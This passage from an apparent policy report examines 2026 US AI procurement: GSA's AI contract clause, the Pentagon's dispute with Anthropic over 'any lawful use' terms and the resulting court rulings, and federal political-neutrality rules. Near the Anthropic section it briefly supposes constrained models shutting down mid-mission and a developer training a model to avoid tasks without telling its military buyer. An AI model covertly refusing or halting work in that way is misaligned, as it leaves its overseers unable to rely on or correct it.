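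GSA scheduled the clause to enter the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, in an update called Refresh 34. Under the March plan, companies on the Schedule would have had 60 days to accept the terms or lose access. If GSA keeps that window and its timetable, the deadline will fall in early January 2027. Formal rulemaking was still to come on 27 November, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

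Until GSA completes that process, it can withdraw the clause by changing its own policy. A company could also challenge the clause in court. Palantir argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. Baker Botts pointed to a federal law under which significant procurement policies may not take effect until 60 days after publication for comment. The June draft largely answers Baker Botts's objection, because GSA published it four months before the clause took effect, although the final wording differs.

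### Data and the records of its use

The clause bars suppliers from training models on government data and from using the data commercially. Under the March draft, a supplier could use the data to perform the contract, to provide support and maintenance, or for any other purpose the contracting officer approved in writing. It could not use the data to improve a model for other customers, to target anyone, or to inform its "advertising, marketing, sales, monetization, strategy, operations or other business decisions". For example, a developer that noticed agencies using its chatbot to draft grant letters could not use those prompts to decide to build a grant-writing product.

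Government data means what officials put into the model and what the model produces for them. Using the model also generates records of when requests arrive, how long they are, which features people choose and what errors occur. Suppliers need some of these records for billing and repairs. The March draft left technical records such as token counts unprotected, provided they contained no "government usage context", a phrase it did not define. In August, Tillipman complained in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (2026) that the second draft still did not specify where the data protections began and ended.

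At a GSA listening session in July, Tillipman proposed testing whether such information was tied to government use, whether it revealed how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this even if no single record revealed it. GSA adopted a very similar test. Under the final definition, government usage context is a record, or several records taken together, that exists because the government used the model under the contract. It must also either reveal how the government works or reasonably support "a material inference" about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods.

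Suppose an office that prepares economic sanctions uses a chatbot to translate documents. The supplier may learn little from the monthly total of tokens beyond what to charge. But hourly logs could show that translations from one language tripled on the weekend before the government announced new sanctions. Although each line of the log is harmless, a foreign government or a trader could take the pattern as a warning. The definition protects the pattern, but suppliers and agencies will have to judge when an inference becomes material. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Tillipman welcomed the definition but said that much work remained.

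The restriction on analysing customers' usage may change suppliers' practice more than any other part of the data terms. Software companies commonly do such analysis to improve their products. For OpenAI, by contrast, the training ban mainly turns an existing policy into a duty to the government. A supplier might find it easier to exclude government accounts from its usage analysis altogether than to assess each pattern.

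Suppliers also gained protection for their own material. The June draft introduced the term "Background Data", and the final clause extends it to proprietary content, knowledge bases and other intellectual property that existed before the contract or that the supplier developed independently of it. For example, if a legal publisher sells an agency a chatbot, the government does not gain ownership of the publisher's commentary when the chatbot quotes it. Hosting, support, security and maintenance firms may also receive government data, but only as far as the contract requires.

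### Testing and suspension

The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. In these assessments, a program sends the model a large set of questions and scores the answers. Under the March draft, suppliers would provide interfaces for the government to run its own tests on the live product. The government could keep its questions and methods secret.

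Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to prepare its model for the exact test, but it also makes errors in the test harder to find. Baker Botts objected that the government might stop using a vendor's product because of results the vendor had never seen, from a method it could not challenge. The final clause adds to this concern by letting the government suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier dealt with the performance problem. The right to suspend matters most where an agency has committed to a fixed volume, and its practical value depends on whether staff have another tool ready.

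Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported testing for bias but told Will that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. GSA removed the list of federal "unbiased AI principles" from the clause, but suppliers must still provide documentation related to those principles on request.

These tests give the government a form of audit access that it often lacked, but they examine only how the product behaves. Although they can show that a model invents legal citations, they cannot easily show that a developer copied an agency's prompts into its training data. An agency could plant an invented phrase in its prompts and look for it in the developer's later models, but a model can be trained on a phrase without repeating it. The government therefore checks compliance with the data terms largely through documents,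 written assurances from suppliers and suppliers' own reports of violations.

### Changes to the model and the terms

A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes the model's output more biased, weakens its safety guardrails or degrades its performance or truthfulness. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the effect, so the notice could arrive after officials had started using the worse version. The duty doesn't give the agency a veto over the change. It covers only the model's behaviour, so a supplier doesn't have to send this notice when it raises its prices or drops an unrelated feature.

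Access to the replacement model helps an agency more than notice alone. The March draft required reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major replacement and 15 before a minor one. An agency could run several hundred of its own past cases through both models and compare the answers before losing access to the old one. Zava, who recommends the final clause as a starting point for private contracts, values it for combining notice, access to the replacement model, and testing by the buyer.

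The clause also makes the supplier's terms more stable. It takes precedence over conflicting company policies, terms of service and click-through agreements, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026). If a developer rewrites its online terms to permit training on customers' prompts, private customers may have to accept the change or leave, but the government's contract still prohibits it.

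The clause overrides a developer's terms only where the two conflict. Under the March draft, a developer's usage policy would often have conflicted with the bar on refusals and been overridden. GSA later removed that bar, so a developer can keep many of its own limits on use, but it still cannot use new online terms to weaken the data protections.

### Subcontractors and open models

The contractor often doesn't run the model, so the clause's effect depends largely on how its duties flow down to other companies. The June draft assigned duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that these could include firms that were not party to the government's contract. A company that had published a model for anyone to download might therefore have had duties concerning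 data it would never receive.

Nvidia strongly opposed this. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer. Nvidia argued that independent publishers could not meet the flow-down terms, which would shut their models out of federal contracts. It also cited a July letter defending open models that it had signed with more than 230 other companies, including Microsoft, Palantir, Google and OpenAI. According to the letter, open models help users avoid lock-in, and closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), submitted by a trade group, asked for an exclusion for open-model developers that do not host their models.

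GSA largely accepted Nvidia's principle. Under the final clause, a contractor must pass the terms to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model and that process, transmit or handle government data. This includes a cloud company that runs the model for the agency, but not a laboratory that only posted the model online.

The final clause also distinguishes models by how much their developers publish. A fully open model comes with its architecture, its parameters (the numbers that determine its answers), its code, and its training and testing data. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters but not the training code and data. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are close to fully open, while Meta's Llama models are open-weight. Contractors must pass on the foreign-control rules for open-weight models, but not for fully open models or open-source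 components. This gives developers a small reason to publish their training data, though few are likely to do so just to spare contractors some screening.

If the terms apply to a subcontractor, the main contractor must use best efforts to vet and oversee it. The contractor shows compliance through its flow-down terms, attestations from subcontractors and records of its checks. It must report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours. Best efforts requires less than guaranteeing the result, but Will presents it as more demanding than the "due diligence" in the June draft.

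### What a small reseller can promise

Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool sends each document to a large developer's model through an API. The company accepted the developer's terms by clicking a button and cannot negotiate them. It signs the government's contract, but the developer controls most of what the government cares about.

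| Government's demand | What the reseller can do | What depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the data | Protect its own copies; choose a service with suitable terms | Keep the data out of its training runs |
| Automated tests | Open its tool to the government | Allow the traffic and keep the model available |
| Notice of harmful changes | Run its own tests and pass on warnings | Disclose changes it has made or discovered |
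| Report of violations | Tell the contracting officer | Tell the reseller what happened |

The developer processes government documents for this contract, so it is probably a subcontractor under the final definition, and the reseller must pass the clause on to it. Precedence settles only what the reseller owes the government, and the developer may owe the reseller only what the click-through terms provide. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members often stand between developers and the government, wrote in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), "Contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control," aLine that Will quotes. Palantir, whose platform offers other developers' models, made a similar objection.

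The reseller's easiest solution is to buy an edition whose developer has already accepted GSA's terms. Large developers with OneGov agreements have a reason to offer one, and resellers could then rely on the developer's attestation instead of negotiating individually. A developer with no federal business might refuse the terms, since losing one reseller would cost it little revenue. The reseller would then have to change models or give up the sale.

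The reseller could instead run an open-weight model on servers it controls. Government documents would then never reach the developer, and the model would stay the same until the reseller chose to replace it, so the reseller could make firm promises about both data and stability. But it would have to find the computing capacity, check the foreign-control rules and take responsibility for testing a model it did not train.

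The liability cap gives the reseller some protection. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's share of decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the contractor would pay at most $100,000 towards removing the tool. The cap does not cover penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly make false statements to obtain federal money and allows private whistleblowers to sue. Commenting on the March draft, Baker Botts warned that a whistleblower would sue the company that held the contract. Liability under the act depends on what the company actually believed, so a reseller that honestly relied on a developer's attestation would have a defence, but one that ignored signs of a violation might not.

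Direct agreements with developers would avoid much of this difficulty. However, Washington Technology's *GSA is preparing an AI-specific acquisition reform rule* (2026) cites a GSA source who said that resellers would remain part of the agency's strategy even as it sought deals with developers directly.

### Effects beyond government data

The clause's data commitments apply only to the government contract, so they do not protect private customers' data. GSA has more influence over the model itself, which government and private customers often share. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) noted that the June draft, despite its new title, still regulated the system as well as the data, as the final clause partly does.

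Contractors must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. If a developer complied by improving the training of a model that serves both government and commercial customers, all of them would benefit. But developers already want their models to be accurate, and a developer that needed to do more for the government could add instructions to its government edition without changing the commercial one.

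The notice requirement could also affect private customers. To warn an agency that an update has weakened a model's safety guardrails, a developer has to measure those guardrails before and after the update. It could then share the results with private customers at little extra cost, although the clause does not require it to. Zava suggests that private buyers ask for similar terms at their next renewal but cautions them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A large bank might get the same notice, but a small business on click-through terms probably could not.

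Federal tests may also uncover faults that affect everyone, but whether other customers benefit depends on where the developer makes the repair. Commenting on the March draft, Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warned that the terms might push vendors into costly "government-only" versions. A developer with such a version can correct a filter or an instruction in that version alone. A fault in the model's parameters is harder to fix only for the government. If both versions run on the same model, the developer must either retrain it, which also helps other customers, or pay to maintain a second model.

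## The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term and Anthropic's refusal

GSA dropped its demand for a licence covering any lawful government purpose after suppliers objected. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, made a similar demand of its AI suppliers and kept it. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the Pentagon cancelled the company's contract and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the law allowed this.

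### From the 2025 contract to the removal order

Military users first got Claude in 2024, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. They used Claude Gov, a version for national-security agencies that handles classified material the standard model may refuse to process. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, the product came with a usage policy and an addendum for government customers, whose prohibitions included lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The brief is one side's account. Anthropic says the Pentagon raised no objection at the time, and a defence security agency granted the company top-secret clearance with the limits in place.

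In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards of the same size, so the Pentagon had other suppliers from the start.

The Pentagon first asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses" in September 2025, during talks about putting the model on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. Anthropic agreed to relax its policy but kept two prohibitions, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, since a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. On surveillance, it argued that the law did not yet account for what AI can do with huge amounts of personal data. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records and use a model to reconstruct each person's movements.

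In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length. That month, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Pentagon officials took it as a sign that the company might one day stop its software from working.

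Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term. By Anthropic's account, he threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to commandeer Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry towards defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to the military and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and had offered to help with the handover.

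On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that military contractors, suppliers and partners could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also required the company to keep serving the military for up to six months. Talks continued, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who led them for the Pentagon, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Later that day Anthropic received formal notice that Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, by about 2 September.

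### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth issued two designations at once, under different laws. One law, section 3252, dates from 2011 and applies only to the Pentagon. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers agencies across the government. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under section 3252 start in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and filed both on 9 March.

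Rita Lin, the trial judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation in late March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on every claim except that Trump had exceeded his authority. She set the designation aside and blocked both the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In her view, the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its opinions on AI safety. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, quotes her finding that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if officials really feared sabotage.

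The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. MeriTalk quoted the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Most of the ruling depends on the meaning of a few verbs. Under the 2018 act, a supply-chain risk exists where someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to spy on its users, deny them its functions or disrupt it. Anthropic argued that the list describes secret, hostile acts. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in its neutral dictionary sense, to arrange or control something skilfully. On that reading, the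 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a company with good intentions can still be a risk.

Anthropic also offered a factual defence, that once the Pentagon has installed Claude on a classified system, the company cannot see how the military uses the model, change it or switch it off. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using models that remain "trapped in amber". The government's case therefore didn't depend on a kill switch, because the Pentagon would need the next version of Claude and Anthropic would decide how that version behaved.

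The 2018 act also allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic listed several, such as ending its contract in the ordinary way or limiting the designation to projects connected with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a complete break to investigating every use of Claude by every main contractor.

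The act normally requires officials to give a company notice and 30 days to respond before they designate it, but Hegseth invoked an exception for urgent threats. The majority held that any procedural error was harmless, since Anthropic received the supporting papers on 19 March, responded to them and lost its request for reconsideration in June. It also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and would not have cared about the company's support for AI regulation.

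Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the verbs together and concluded that Congress meant intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, which would not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also noted that, under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, highlights this consequence in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

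| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for speech | Refusal of a contract term |

The different wording explains part of the split. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will subvert a system, and an American company arguing openly over a contract is hard to describe as an adversary. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that narrower definition. But the wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Lin examined the designation alongside the president's ban and the order to contractors, both of which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to change suppliers. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the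 narrower exclusion and deferred more to the Pentagon on national security.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive.

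The legislative history of the 2018 act may help Anthropic if the court considers it. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had left evidence of the threats it had in mind. The Senate report on the bill discusses Kaspersky, a Russian software company, and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. In each case the fear was that a foreign government would exploit access to American systems. A court that looks only at the text can still reach the majority's result, since Congress did not include the word "foreign" in the definition.

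### What the other developers accepted

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to use AI on its classified networks. It soon added Oracle. All eight companies agreed to lawful operational use. Some of them develop models, while others mainly supply chips or computing capacity, so limits on what a model may do matter less to them.

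OpenAI has published more about its terms than most developers. It reached its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but says it kept three limits, which prohibit mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit statement that the military would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

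These limits resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI secured them differently. The weapons restriction applies where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so it adds little to existing rules. OpenAI relies more on technical control. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved in the work. It also says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so relaxing those rules later would not widen the permitted uses.

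OpenAI may have more power to interrupt the military's use of its models than Anthropic had. Anthropic said it could not monitor Claude or turn it off on a classified system, but a company that runs its own filters in the cloud can block a request. The Pentagon accepted this ability in OpenAI, which had agreed to its "any lawful use" term. If the Pentagon later found the filters too strict, the D.C. Circuit's definition would let it treat OpenAI as a risk too. Henderson similarly argued that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

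Google's agreement reportedly states that the military should not use the company's AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Under such terms, officials know what the supplier expects, but the supplier has little it can enforce.

The largest changes in the developers' published policies came before the "any lawful use" order. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Neither company was responding to the order, but both had already removed their clearest grounds for objecting to it by the time it was issued. The prospect of defence work may well have influenced them, but so may competition and a changed political climate.

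Anthropic had also made concessions. Its original addendum restricted several military uses, but by the end of the talks it was defending only two restrictions. The Pentagon thus got most of what it wanted through negotiation, when the company risked losing only the Pentagon's business.

Accepting the term for military use would not have forced any of these developers to change what they offered other customers. Claude Gov already had its own guardrails and its own addendum, so Anthropic could have removed the two prohibitions for the Pentagon alone at almost no cost. The supplier's inequality set out earlier compares only money, so it predicts that Anthropic would accept. Anthropic refused because it objected to the uses themselves, which a government-only version would still have allowed.

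### What refusal cost Anthropic

The lost contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Spread over two years, the $200 million contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

The designation could do more damage, because it affected sales to other companies. Defence contractors may not use Claude on Pentagon work, and for months it was unclear whether they could use it elsewhere, since Hegseth's announcement had ruled out all business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later told the court that the section 3252 designation was narrower and that contractors could still use Claude for commercial customers and other federal agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By July, the government was arguing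 that the wider ban was no longer part of the case, according to Parloff's report from the hearing, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

Contractors may still prefer to avoid Claude. An engineering firm with both military and civilian clients would have to keep Claude out of one set of projects and be able to prove it, so buying a different model for everyone is simpler. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. On 3 September, a week after Lin's decision, Michael declared that Anthropic remained a designated risk for the whole defence industry (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)).

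Anthropic's estimates of its losses are much larger than the value of the contract. In March it gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that by September the company was saying the designation had cost it billions in lost business. A company asking a court for emergency relief has a strong incentive to estimate its losses generously, because it must show serious harm and nobody can observe the deals it would otherwise have made.

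If the true loss was $2 billion a year, it was ten times the contract's maximum value but only about 3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter, which was $68 billion. Revenue had grown almost fivefold since February. The designation evidently did not stop the company from growing, although it might have grown faster without it.

Civilian agencies also came back after Lin's August ruling removed the president's ban, and in October GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic. The lasting financial cost is therefore mainly lost business in defence and with companies that do some defence work. If the ban and Hegseth's original order to contractors had survived, the cost could have been far higher, because Anthropic depends on cloud companies that also supply the military. Two of them, Amazon and Google, each own more than 10% of Anthropic.

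The Pentagon's contract was worth well under 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and the prospect of losing it did not persuade Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" term. The Pentagon then threatened Anthropic's sales to thousands of other customers, and Anthropic still refused. Its competitors accepted the same term, which brought them a share of the work Anthropic was losing. Because the Pentagon had several capable suppliers, it could get the term into almost every contract without persuading Anthropic, the company that objected most.

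In doing so, the Pentagon gave up Claude, which by Anthropic's account defence officials had called "far and away the best" AI model. The Pentagon then had to remove Claude from systems in which it was already embedded, and needed up to six months to do so.

### A supplier's veto and a buyer's punishment

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander has to know beforehand what a weapon or an intelligence tool will do. Words such as "autonomous" and "mass" are imprecise. A missile-defence system may have only seconds to fire, with no time for a person to approve each shot, and it may be unclear whether the supplier's usage policy counts that as autonomous warfare. If the supplier and the military read the policy differently, they could discover the disagreement in the middle of an operation. Katsas took this seriously, describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting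 down and causing missions to fail.

Another question is who should set the limits on military force. Congress and the president, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to voters for those limits. If every supplier adds its own conditions, the military ends up operating under a patchwork of private rules that the public cannot change. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to letting a supplier that missions depend on keep control over lawful uses.

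These are good reasons to buy from someone else. Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could do so, and told the appeals court that it was not asking for its contract back. The government needs a further argument for the designation, and the most plausible one concerns contractors. If Palantir builds Claude into a targeting system, ending Anthropic's direct contract does not remove Claude from that system. But the Pentagon can also tell Palantir what to use through ordinary changes to Palantir's contract. That would have been slower than a designation, as the majority observed, but it would not have called an American company a threat to national security.

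Anthropic's best argument is about how other developers will respond. The company that trained a model usually knows most about where it fails, and by putting limits in writing it shares that knowledge with the buyer before anyone relies on the product. If such limits can lead to a blacklist, a cautious developer will stop writing them down. It might accept any use and hope the model doesn't fail, or it might train the model to avoid certain tasks without telling the military. In its brief, Anthropic made the related point that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly.

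The Pentagon also said it had no intention of using Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). If so, the two limits would have constrained it little in practice, and Amodei said he knew of no operation they had obstructed. Officials could answer that plans change in wartime and that they were defending a principle about who decides. Anthropic was also defending a principle, which helps explain why the dispute was so hard to settle even though neither side was planning the prohibited uses.

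The evidence for a chilling effect is still weak. Employees of OpenAI and Google were worried enough about one to file a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Their employers signed with the Pentagon anyway, but both had relaxed their policies before the dispute, and OpenAI announced its own limits without being punished. A clearer test would come if one of these companies tried to tighten its military terms while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood.

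### Stable policies when the buyer wants the change

A public buyer usually asks for stable policies because it fears that the supplier will change the rules once the buyer depends on the product. In this case, the Pentagon changed its requirements, while Anthropic's two main limits had stayed the same since 2024. A clause requiring Anthropic to give notice of changes would not have helped either side, because Anthropic had changed nothing that the Pentagon wanted to keep.

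An "any lawful use" term gives the buyer some stability because the supplier can no longer narrow the permitted uses. The supplier has less certainty, because what is lawful depends on statutes, executive orders and the Pentagon's own directives, and the government can change the last two without Congress. If the Pentagon withdrew a directive requiring human judgement over the use of force, it could use a developer's model for work that was off limits when the developer accepted the term. OpenAI tries to prevent this by referring to the rules in force at signing, so that later changes would not widen the permitted uses.

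Keeping the same model for three years might suit an agency that checks invoices, but it would not solve the problem for the Pentagon, which wants improvements as they appear. Each new version gives the developer another opportunity to change how the product behaves, so the parties have to agree on how they will settle later disagreements as well as on what is permitted today. A contract could fix the permitted uses for its full term, require notice from whichever side wanted to change them, and provide for a paid handover period if the two sides could not agree. Amodei's offer to help move the military to another supplier would have fitted such an arrangement.

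A supplier would also want the government to promise that a disagreement would lead to nothing worse than ordinary termination. That promise is difficult to get in a contract, because US courts are reluctant to find that an agency has bargained away a national security power Congress gave it. A contracting officer could agree to every other term and still be unable to rule out a designation by the secretary. Unless Congress amends the 2018 act or the full D.C. Circuit reads it more narrowly, a developer that sells to the Pentagon has to accept that risk.

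## US rules that make political neutrality a condition of sale

Another set of federal rules, starting with an executive order in July 2025, concerns how a model answers questions, whereas the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what officials may do with a model. A demand about a model's answers can affect private customers more easily than a data clause can. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of the order. But both had already made neutrality a goal, and outside researchers found no general shift in the political leanings of mainstream chatbots.

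### From two principles to contract terms

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only large language models built according to two principles. Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that it does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

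That last exception is broad. A developer can meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing its evaluations, its specifications or the model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). A company that told its model to favour free-market answers on housing, and published the instruction, could argue that it had complied. The order includes no similar option for the truth-seeking principle.

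The White House budget office, OMB, had 120 days to turn the principles into purchasing guidance. It issued a memo three weeks late, on 11 December 2025, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats the ban on favouring "ideological dogmas" but leaves out the phrase "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

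Some agencies ask for more than OMB's minimum. In May 2026, the Energy Department published its own standard clause in a letter to contracting officers also titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Department of Energy, 2026).

| | OMB's minimum | Energy Department's clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier hands over | Usage policy; a model, system or data card; user guidance; a channel for complaints | Similar documents, plus bias-test results, system prompts and safety policies on request |
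| What the contract requires | Compliance with both principles | No systematic slant in default answers, yearly rechecks, advance notice of relevant changes |
| What happens on breach | Termination if the supplier refuses to correct the problem | Time to correct it, then withheld payment, suspended functions, a poor performance record or termination |

The cards in OMB's list are documents in which a developer summarises a model's training, known risks and test scores. Large developers already publish most of this material, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work. For riskier uses, such as a chatbot that answers the public, an agency can also ask which outputs the developer's filters block, whether any training took place abroad, and what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. Under that wording, a developer might have to list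 changes it made for California as well as for the European Union.

OMB tells agencies to label these requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end a contract for default. Under the executive order, a supplier that fails to fix a violation within a reasonable time must also pay for the removal of its product. OMB exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences.

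The Energy Department's clause is stricter than the order about what counts as bias. The order prohibits partisan judgements that a developer intentionally builds in and hides from users. A supplier can breach the Energy clause even if the slant is unintentional or disclosed. If the department finds systematic bias, the supplier must correct it at its own expense by adjusting the model or its configuration. The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier but, for now, not to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

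The Pentagon gave its buyers guidance on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that John Tenaglia, who directs the department's contracting policy, called compliance mandatory and supplied three templates. The office that needs a model uses the first to select the transparency requirements for the purchase. The other two contain instructions to bidders about documents, and language for the final contract. Buyers may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

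Defense Secretary Hegseth had promised "objectively truthful AI capabilities" in January, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, objected that the strategy made "model objectivity" a main purchasing standard without defining the term. Tenaglia's memo advises buyers to define key terms in their contracts, so two military offices could still define neutrality differently.

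### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI published its evaluation on 9 October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025). The evaluation used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. One question about the border included the phrase "racist border militarization", and another included "our country is being invaded". A model then graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's anger.

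The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers and was also one of the models tested.

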